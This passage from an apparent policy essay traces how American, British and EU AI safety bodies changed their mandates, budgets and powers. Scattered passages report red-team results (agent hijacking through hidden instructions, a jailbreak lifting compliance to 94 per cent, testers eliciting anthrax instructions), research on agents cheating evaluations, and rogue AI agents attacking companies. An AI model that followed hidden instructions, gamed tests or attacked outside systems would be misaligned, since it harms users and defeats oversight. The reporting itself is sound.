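Replacing fairness with "ideological bias" kept the institute in politics, because judging a chatbot's ideology is at least as contentious as judging whether a hiring program discriminates. The request was also unrelated to security, since a chatbot's politics do not help anyone attack a power grid. But it came with the new administration, which makes it redirection. It seems to have had little effect on testing. NIST's overview of the institute's tests in March 2026 covers general abilities, weapons and hacking, Chinese models, and attacks on AI agents, but includes no test of American models for political bias.

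Deleting subjects from the risk framework is the opposite of mission creep. The framework is voluntary, so companies can keep working on misinformation. Still, the administration was reacting to an election rather than to new evidence about AI, and a future president could restore the deleted subjects. NIST was slow to comply and still listed the revised framework as future work eight months after the plan appeared.

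The "woke AI" order is more defensible than its nickname suggests. A government may choose what it buys, and few people would want a benefits office to use a chatbot that argues with them about politics. Trump left the detailed guidance to the Office of Management and Budget and gave the institute no part in enforcement. But a developer that trains one model for all its customers may change it for everyone to keep a federal contract. An administration that had just promised to end censorship thus created the kind of indirect pressure that the Competitive Enterprise Institute calls regulatory dark matter.

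The institute's tests of DeepSeek come closest to the boundary between security and speech. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run. In September 2025, the institute published a comparison of three of them with four American models. Part of it measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file and someone else's AI agent follows them. For tests of this kind, the institute's staff have built a copy of an office software suite containing thousands of invented documents. They also have a system that repeatedly alters attacks and keeps the ones that work best.

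According to the Commerce Department's announcement, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These were ordinary security tests, but the staff also checked how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

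This last test can reasonably be considered security work too. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a slant in a Chinese model may be government policy, and a company that builds a product on the model could pass the slant on to customers without their knowing its source. But someone in a federal office had to decide which political statements count as Chinese propaganda and which of them are false. Most Americans would accept the office's view of the Tiananmen Square killings, but the staff could run the same test on any political subject by changing the questions. They also had to score American models for comparison with DeepSeek. CISA's work on misinformation also began with a foreign government that few Americans would defend, and it expanded to domestic posts in under three years.

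The White House ordered the narrative test, so the staff did not expand the institute's mission on their own. The test remains a legitimate security task as long as the institute uses it to judge adversaries' models and only publishes the results. If officials began asking American developers to change their models' answers, they would be doing what Lutnick accused their predecessors of doing.

### Promoting American AI

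Industrial policy has changed the institute more than speech has. In March 2026, NIST presented five "focus areas" for the institute. The first was the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". Secure deployment came fourth, after shaping international conditions in favour of American AI and tracking competition with China. NIST and the White House science office were also arranging online meetings about what stops hospitals, schools and financial firms from using AI. NIST planned to use the answers to list evaluation projects for the institute that would lower those barriers.

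These tasks also came from elected officials. George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) reproduces the July 2025 order in which Trump set out to have other countries adopt American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models". The institute was easy to recruit for this purpose because it was part of NIST, which has long had a duty to support industry, within the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. When NIST announced a research agreement on manufacturing, its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, said the aim was "to remove barriers to American AI innovation". Supporters who put a safety office in that department in 2023 took the risk that its purpose would change, largely regardless of who worked there.

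A body that promotes a product has a reason to overlook its dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided those jobs in 1974. The institute's conflict is milder because it regulates nothing, but it still affects how far anyone can rely on its comparisons. When Lutnick released the DeepSeek results, he presented them as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may be correct, but a foreign ministry choosing between a Chinese and an American model would still want results from a tester with no stake in the answer.

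The agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, is closer to the institute's original work. According to NIST, the institute helps evaluate models at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's platform for agencies that want to use AI. It makes sense for the government's own experts to look for security flaws before officials put sensitive documents into a model. The agreement also means that a developer could lose sales if its model tests badly. GSA must follow the "woke AI" order too, so it could one day ask the institute to test for political neutrality as a service to a buyer, with no change to the institute's mandate, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

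NIST's part in the Genesis Mission, by contrast, is poor evidence of mission creep at the institute, because NIST is the institute's parent agency and not itself a safety agency. Trump launched the programme in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) lists NIST among the agencies that his science adviser is to coordinate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST signed an agreement on the programme with the Energy Department's Office of Science in August 2026. Using AI to find new materials is normal work for a physics laboratory like NIST.

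### A small budget and little independence

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, so if its directors were trying to maximize its budget, they failed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funds at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Either sum is a small fraction of the British institute's budget. Prices rose during those three years and developers released many more models, so the institute had less to spend on each model.

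The institute's leadership was less steady than its funding. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report of 8 November.

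Officials also made the institute's work harder to see. In May, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that these new agreements built on older ones, which had been renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

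The halt may not have been complete. NIST's page on the institute lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The ban may have begun after that assessment, or it may have covered only American models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Publication matters a great deal because the institute cannot forbid a release. When results stay secret, buyers and legislators cannot act on them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning.

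AP also reported that, according to two former officials who asked not to be named, the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. Two anonymous sources are not conclusive, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions, but their account is plausible because the White House had already removed one director that year.

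The institute's closeness to the White House had not brought it much influence by then. Its staff apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the administration imposed export controls on it, but Transformer found that their results had little effect on the decision. The White House's June 2026 order on early government access to models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the arrangement covers.

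Much of the institute's original work continued. Two sources told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, whose appointment The Federalist had treated as an ideological takeover, was still its head of AI safety. In October 2026 the institute, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that it is contained before the agents resume work. These practices address loss of control, though they are presented as security work. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own AI had gone rogue and attacked the company Hugging Face, so officials could now call the risk "demonstrable", as the 2025 mandate requires.

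### The bill to write it into law

A bipartisan bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would establish the institute by statute under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what the institute now receives, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

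The $20 million figure came from House procedure, not from an estimate of what the work costs. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents bills from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which in this case was $20 million. Obernolte called that "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, the annual amount in his earlier draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

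Niskanen would have expected that admission, because in his theory legislators cannot tell what a bureau's work costs. His theory fits the rest of the episode less well, because the public requests for more money came from outside the institute. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, favoured an increase, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the committee in July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The institute's staff may have made the same case in private, and a budget maximizer would willingly let others make it in public. But an office that had just lost a director and could not publish its own results was in a poor position to campaign for more money.

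OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to AP. Its motives could be mixed. A developer may want competent testers because it takes the danger seriously, because federal testing might prevent stricter state laws, or because it knows a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. Winfree suspected this last motive when companies asked for a permanent institute in 2024.

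The committee put other work for NIST, such as research on the origin of digital content and better measurement of data centres' energy and water use, into separate bills instead of adding unrelated tasks to this one to win votes. The bills may not stay separate. None of the package's bills from the committee had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and Obernolte suggested that the pieces could become a single bill for a vote in December. Combining them would bring back the bargaining that gives agencies extra duties before they open.

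H.R. 9363 has passed one committee, but no floor vote has been reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. If the bill does not pass before that Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must introduce it again. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that the bill could survive the change of majority. But Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the Great American AI Act draft with Obernolte, was reworking another of their bills in November and was prepared to advance it without him.

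Other proposals would do more to turn a testing office into a regulator. Part of the draft Great American AI Act would move the institute out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors who inspect developers' models. The largest developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a stricter bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to submit powerful models for review before release and would generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations. They could release a model anyway if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the National Security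 Agency would conduct the reviews, so testing could become mandatory without involving the institute.

### Which prediction came true

Redirection explains this history best. Elected officials and their appointees ordered every large change in the institute's subjects, and they could do so quickly because no statute prevented it. The institute followed its overseers, much as Weingast and Moran thought the Federal Trade Commission had followed Congress. But the institute's effective overseer was the White House, and Congress could only ask why the reports had stopped.

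The institute did take on new subjects, but the theory of mission creep requires that its staff or their clients pushed for them. The clearest case of staff taking up new work on their own is their published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluators' tests, a neighbouring technical problem of the kind one would expect from Wilson's and Dunleavy's theories. The evidence against creep from within is good but not conclusive, because agency officials often help draft the instructions they receive, and the public record could understate their part in the larger changes.

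The institute has not grown as predicted so far. Its budget stayed flat while its work increased, and it gained no power over developers. Whether doubling the budget under H.R. 9363 would change that depends on how fast the workload grows.

This history offers little evidence about whether emergency powers persist, because the institute had none. Its survival is mildly surprising, because three of Lewis's risk factors for closure applied to it in 2025: it had no statute, the new president came from the other party, and his party also controlled Congress. Under Lewis's definition it does not quite count as closed, since Lutnick changed its name and many of its functions but left it inside NIST. Still, someone who wanted the 2023 institute abolished could fairly claim to have mostly succeeded.

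The libertarian objection's fourth premise covers this outcome, since it includes an agency passing to politicians who want it for something else. The history gives much less support to the fifth premise, which requires the result to be a serious loss of liberty. The "woke AI" order may have put pressure on developers, but it did not do so through the institute. The changes mainly damaged the institute's independence and the public's knowledge of its findings.

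Transformer expects a statute to help insulate the institute from political influence. A statute would protect the institute's existence and list of duties, which would help if a Commerce Secretary wanted to rewrite them. It would do less to prevent a repeat of 2026, when the White House removed a director and the administration stopped publication without changing the mandate. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the institute to publish its assessments by a fixed deadline, except for details that would help an attacker. Congress could also try to limit the grounds for dismissing the director, though the courts might not allow it.

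## How founding texts and ministers set the limits in Britain and the European Union

The British institute has no statute either. Ministers set it up through a policy paper, and they can change what it works on by announcement. The European Union instead wrote the risks that its AI Office supervises into a law, the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose any amendment, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree to it.

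### Britain's broad beginning

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Staff were to test models for abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, for weak safeguards, for signs that people could lose control of the models, and for harms to society, including biased answers, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

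The paper defined AI safety broadly, covering physical, psychological, social and economic harms to anyone from one person to the whole world. It also said that "as the Institute grows, these focuses are likely to expand." Critics of mission creep could cite that sentence as a clear warning, but work on bias was already part of the mandate.

The paper limited the institute's powers much more than the subjects it could study. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify systems as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It also began with fewer tasks than its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen Britain's AI industry. The technology department kept both of those tasks. Ministers expected safety research to encourage people to adopt AI, but they did not make promotion part of the institute's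 work, whereas the Commerce Department in America later did.

### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

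Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His account conflicts with the founding paper, which listed bias and discrimination among the things to test, but it may better describe the staff's work. The results the institute published in May 2024, on five unnamed models, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, AI agents and safeguards. If those results are representative, the renaming brought the mandate into line with existing work.

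People who wanted the broader remit took the change seriously. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute objected to the closer ties with defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), arguing that frontier models have security flaws of their own.

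The British government still planned to work on bias. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department would do so through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems do what their makers claim. People who worry about one agency's reach could welcome this, but it would not satisfy those who want the government to leave the subject alone.

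| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Renaming, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | The main focus |
| Loss of control | Included | Kept |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Removed |
| Persuasion | Included, both as misuse and as a harm to society | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not named | Added, with a criminal misuse team |
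| Security agencies | A source of expertise | Named partners, including the defence ministry's laboratory |

The criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Fraud and abuse images are serious crimes, but neither threatens mass death, so the renaming moved the institute's focus away from political disputes and also somewhat away from catastrophic risks. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to test models from any country and that he had launched the new team himself. Officials may have suggested either idea to him, but the public evidence indicates that he redirected the institute.

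Some of the institute's best-known work on persuasion came after the renaming, which can make the topic look like a later addition. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the institute, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to language models about 707 political issues. Extra training and better prompts made the models more persuasive, and the most effective methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

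This is the step from testing persuasion on a model's operators to testing it on voters, and the 2023 paper allowed it. The researchers measured an effect without asking any developer to change what a model says about politics, but they had to score political claims for accuracy. Five months before they published the results, Kyle had promised that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, though this did not rule out research on political speech.

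### Money and staff

The institute has grown a good deal since 2023. The figures below come from the founding paper, the AI Safety Institute (2024), Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the New York Times report *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express, Mint's *AI oversight* and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

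| Date | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | £100 million initially, for the Taskforce | The Taskforce's research team |
| February 2024 | No new figure | Two dozen researchers |
| June 2025 | £240 million in the Spending Review | No new figure |
| May 2026 | £360 million of government backing | Roughly 100 employees |
| September 2026 | About £66 million a year | No new figure |
| October 2026 | An additional £120 million | No new figure |

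The sums cover different periods and probably overlap, so they should not be added together. The staff figures do not match exactly because the first counts only researchers.

In 2023 the British government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money. That condition gives the institute's managers a reason to keep finding dangers, which is the problem that supporters of budget-maximization theory would expect. But finance ministries ordinarily ask for this kind of justification. AI models also became far more capable over the same period, so the institute's growth alone does not show that it is too large.

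Estimates of the funding gap between the British and American institutes differ mainly because they include different American funds. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American one. It uses an American figure of about $15 million, which includes half of the technology loan. The AP report published by ABC News counts only the $10 million appropriation, which it puts at about one-eighth of the British budget.

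These ratios imply British budgets of nearly $90 million and about $80 million. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, Mint's £66 million is $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. The two published ratios are therefore compatible, and the first seems the better guide to what the institutes could spend in 2026. Neither ratio covers all government testing in each country. The National Security Agency, for example, also takes part in American reviews. Some of the British money also goes to outsiders, since the AI Security Institute has given more than £15 million in research grants.

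The British testers seem to get results for the money. A New York Times reporter watched four of them use thousands of automated prompts to make a chatbot give instructions for making anthrax. They also broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American one found. The American institute may have reported weaknesses privately, so the documents are better evidence that the British institute is skilled than that the American one failed.

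In its October 2026 Budget, the British government assigned many new AI problems to bodies other than its existing AI safety agency. HM Treasury announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical computer networks, and £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's effects on the economy. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go rogue. If the existing agency had been trying to expand, it would have wanted at least the biosecurity and rogue-agent work, since both are close to what it already does. A libertarian would take only modest comfort from this, because the state is still growing through new agencies.

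### New tasks without new powers

Andy Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, as Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* reported. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, he also split up the technology department and sent its work on online safety and misinformation to the culture department. The institute no longer shares a minister with the officials who deal with false claims online, which makes it a little harder for the two jobs to merge as they did at CISA. It is now in the same department as the officials who promote AI in the civil service.

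Ministers then gave it more to do. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that it would help two other public bodies work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that in late November Burnham asked it to publish details of new international standards and a letter briefing him on the risk of AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. He also offered its expertise to other countries. This mostly expands the original work on loss of control, although helping with live incidents is more operational than testing.

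Some legislators wanted the institute to do more. In a Commons exchange in May, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that its testing "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The institute could not have blocked a release even if it had tested for such images. The minister had just pointed to a new criminal justice law that lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, so the institute did not have to take on the job of preventing such images.

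The institute still depends on developers' consent, and it turned out to depend on the US government's too. For a few weeks, Washington may have restricted the institute's work more than any British minister had. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute disclosed that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

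A statute could require developers to give access, at least as a condition of selling in Britain. In November 2024 Kyle said that a planned bill would make the developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, but the bill never appeared. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, was asked that October about binding regulatory functions and described the institute's commitment to scientific research.

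The government's language became firmer after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in an October speech, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He planned to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes a backbencher's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which was unlikely to pass because it lacked government support.

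Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Giving the legal powers to another body is one way to ease this pressure. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. In November 2026 the Commons business and science committee also called for a regulator, in a report summarized in Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's proposed regulator could pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

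Separating the jobs would let the institute keep its narrow remit, and developers might speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. But the regulator would have most of the powers that opponents of an agency fear, and its own founding law would need to set limits.

### What the European Union means by systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act addressed bias before it addressed catastrophe, the reverse of the fear that rules against catastrophe will spread to bias. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law for particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and policing. That proposal already included protection against discrimination. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models later, mainly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

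Those rules depend on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

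The Act presumes that a model falls in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. An explanatory passage at the front of the Act gives examples of these risks, including chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but also harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation.

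Protecting "the society as a whole" could justify work on nearly anything. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities limits the definition more. Companies discriminated with crude hiring software long before frontier models existed, so it is doubtful that discrimination meets this requirement, even though the explanatory passage mentions it.

### How discrimination left the Code of Practice

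The Act leaves the details to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society, and the AI Office ran the process.

| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Large-scale discrimination" is a listed systemic risk |
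| Second draft, December 2024 | The listed risk becomes large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | It moves to a list of further risks that developers may need to consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | It is only an example of a risk to fundamental rights |

The final code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
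2. Loss of control.
3. Cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using broad categories taken from the Act, including risks to fundamental rights. If a developer concluded that its model posed a systemic risk of discrimination, it would have to address that risk. But the developer makes the initial judgement, and it has little reason to volunteer for more work.

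Civil society groups objected to this shift. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that the third draft had made it optional to assess many threats to fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the process in March 2025 because it thought the code neglected the public's access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that a code should not narrow a law that elected legislators had passed.

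Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the final code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". That sounds like a charge of mission creep, although the drafters had already removed the most politically contentious item from the compulsory list. Google signed but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

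The legislators had the stronger argument about democratic authority, though the drafters perhaps read the definition better. Manipulation is a harder case. Propaganda is also much older than AI, but a model that can hold millions of personal conversations at once adds something new, and the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues make the concern reasonable. Still, this part of the code is the most likely to affect speech, because someone has to decide when persuasion becomes harmful distortion, and a cautious developer may stop its model from helping with ordinary campaigning.

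### The AI Office's powers

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through the AI Office. An investigation can begin with a request for documents. If the documents are not enough, the office can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to withdraw or recall the model, and it can restrict the model's sale.

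The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Developers can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Commission also designed the AI Office as a tool of industrial policy. It set up the office in 2024 with teams for innovation and robotics alongside those for safety and regulation. Unlike the American institute, the office had the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating AI from the beginning.

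In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images made without the consent of the person shown.

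The Commission's original proposal, published in November 2025, did not contain the ban. Parliament and the member states added it after Grok users flooded the social network X with sexualised pictures of real people. Andreessen's slippery slope starts with restrictions on content this vile, so the ban is consistent with his first step. It is not evidence of the next step, because the pictures injure identifiable people and restricting them does not require an official to judge anyone's opinions. His prediction would be much more plausible if legislators or the AI Office later used the ban as a precedent for restricting lawful political material.

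The Commission asked to expand the role of its own AI Office. The original Act already let the office supervise an AI system whose developer had also built the underlying model. The Commission proposed making it the sole supervisor of most such systems, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It argued that one authority would be simpler than 27 national ones. That may well be right, but it is also what Niskanen would expect an official to say. The proposal is the clearest sign in the European record of internal pressure to expand, but the Commission could not make the change without the legislators' agreement.

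### Whether breadth in a law is creep

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Negotiators had settled much of the text on general-purpose models in private, but the definition of systemic risk was public before the vote. If the AI Office now investigates a threat to fundamental rights, that is not mission creep, because the legislature gave it that job.

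A libertarian can fairly object that this definition of creep excludes the worst case. If a legislature gives an agency authority over every subject from the start, later creep is impossible, but the agency may still threaten liberty more than a narrow one that drifts. That objection is to what voters' representatives chose, so stricter supervision of officials would not answer it. It also does not support a prediction that an agency created only to prevent mass death will end up policing speech.

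An agency can also expand its work within a broad law. The AI Office could stretch "the society as a whole" much as American officials stretched "relevant" in section 215 of the Patriot Act. The EU's charter of rights would limit this to some extent, because it protects freedom of expression as well as prohibiting discrimination. An order requiring a developer to address a risk outside the four listed in the code would be a useful early warning, especially if it depended on judging lawful opinions.

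Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit in one announcement, and a successor could put it back just as fast. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, even though legislators were hurrying to change the high-risk duties before they began in August. The British arrangement suits people who expect ministers to make good corrections. The European one protects better against a bad minister, but it also makes a bad definition harder to fix quickly. A British statute would fall between the two, because a government with a Commons majority can usually amend a law more easily than the EU can.

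The European remit is less fixed than the Act suggests. Discrimination came off the compulsory list in the eight months between the first draft and the final code, without any legislator voting to remove it. A later code could restore it the same way, because the Act still contains the words "fundamental rights".

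## Emergency controls on AI models and what remained after them

Britain and the European Union changed their AI bodies mainly through ordinary politics. Of the three, only the United States has used something close to an emergency power against frontier models. In June 2026 its Commerce Department restricted two models so severely that their developer switched them off worldwide for more than two weeks. The department then lifted the restrictions, so the episode is a small test of the ratchet effect.

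### How long emergency powers last

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared national emergencies were still in force, the oldest being Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration now lapses after a year unless the president renews it by sending Congress a notice and publishing it in the Federal Register. Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so ending an emergency against his wishes usually takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

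Presidents routinely renew most declarations of national emergency. About forty were in force at the start of 2025, and President Trump added several that year. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis. But roughly half of the emergencies declared since 1976 have ended. That share is a better guide to whether an emergency will last than the age of those still in force, which leaves out every emergency that has ended. Most of those still in force also have the narrow purpose of providing a legal basis for economic sanctions.

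Export controls depended on one of these emergencies. The law authorizing them expired in August 2001, and George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, until 2018, and presidents kept renewing the emergency after that. The rules that the Commerce Department applied to AI models in 2026 had therefore rested for seventeen years on an emergency that existed mostly because Congress had not passed a law.

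Restrictions from the Covid-19 pandemic ended more reliably. Researchers at Oxford University tracked school closures, travel bans, stay-at-home orders and similar measures in more than 180 countries from 2020 to 2022. By the end of that period, their index of strictness had fallen to a low level in most of them. But the index covers only measures in force, and a government can stop using a power without giving it up. Britain let most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act expire in March 2022, and France ended its state of health emergency that summer. Hungary's government replaced its pandemic emergency with one it justified by the war in Ukraine, then kept extending the new one. The American emergency declaration lasted until April 2023, when President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending it.

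Controls on who may use an AI model fall somewhere between lockdowns and sanctions powers, because the developer and its customers notice them at once but most of the public does not. Lockdowns burdened nearly everyone every day, and governments had to keep enforcing them. Most voters don't feel the effects of a sanctions power, and renewing it takes one signature.

### The reporting rule of 2023

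The first federal duty on frontier developers also rested on a law passed during an earlier emergency. In his October 2023 order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War and has renewed dozens of times since. The Act lets the government demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence. Biden applied it to anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Those developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

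Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for war, not to supervise software. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the duty after less than fifteen months.

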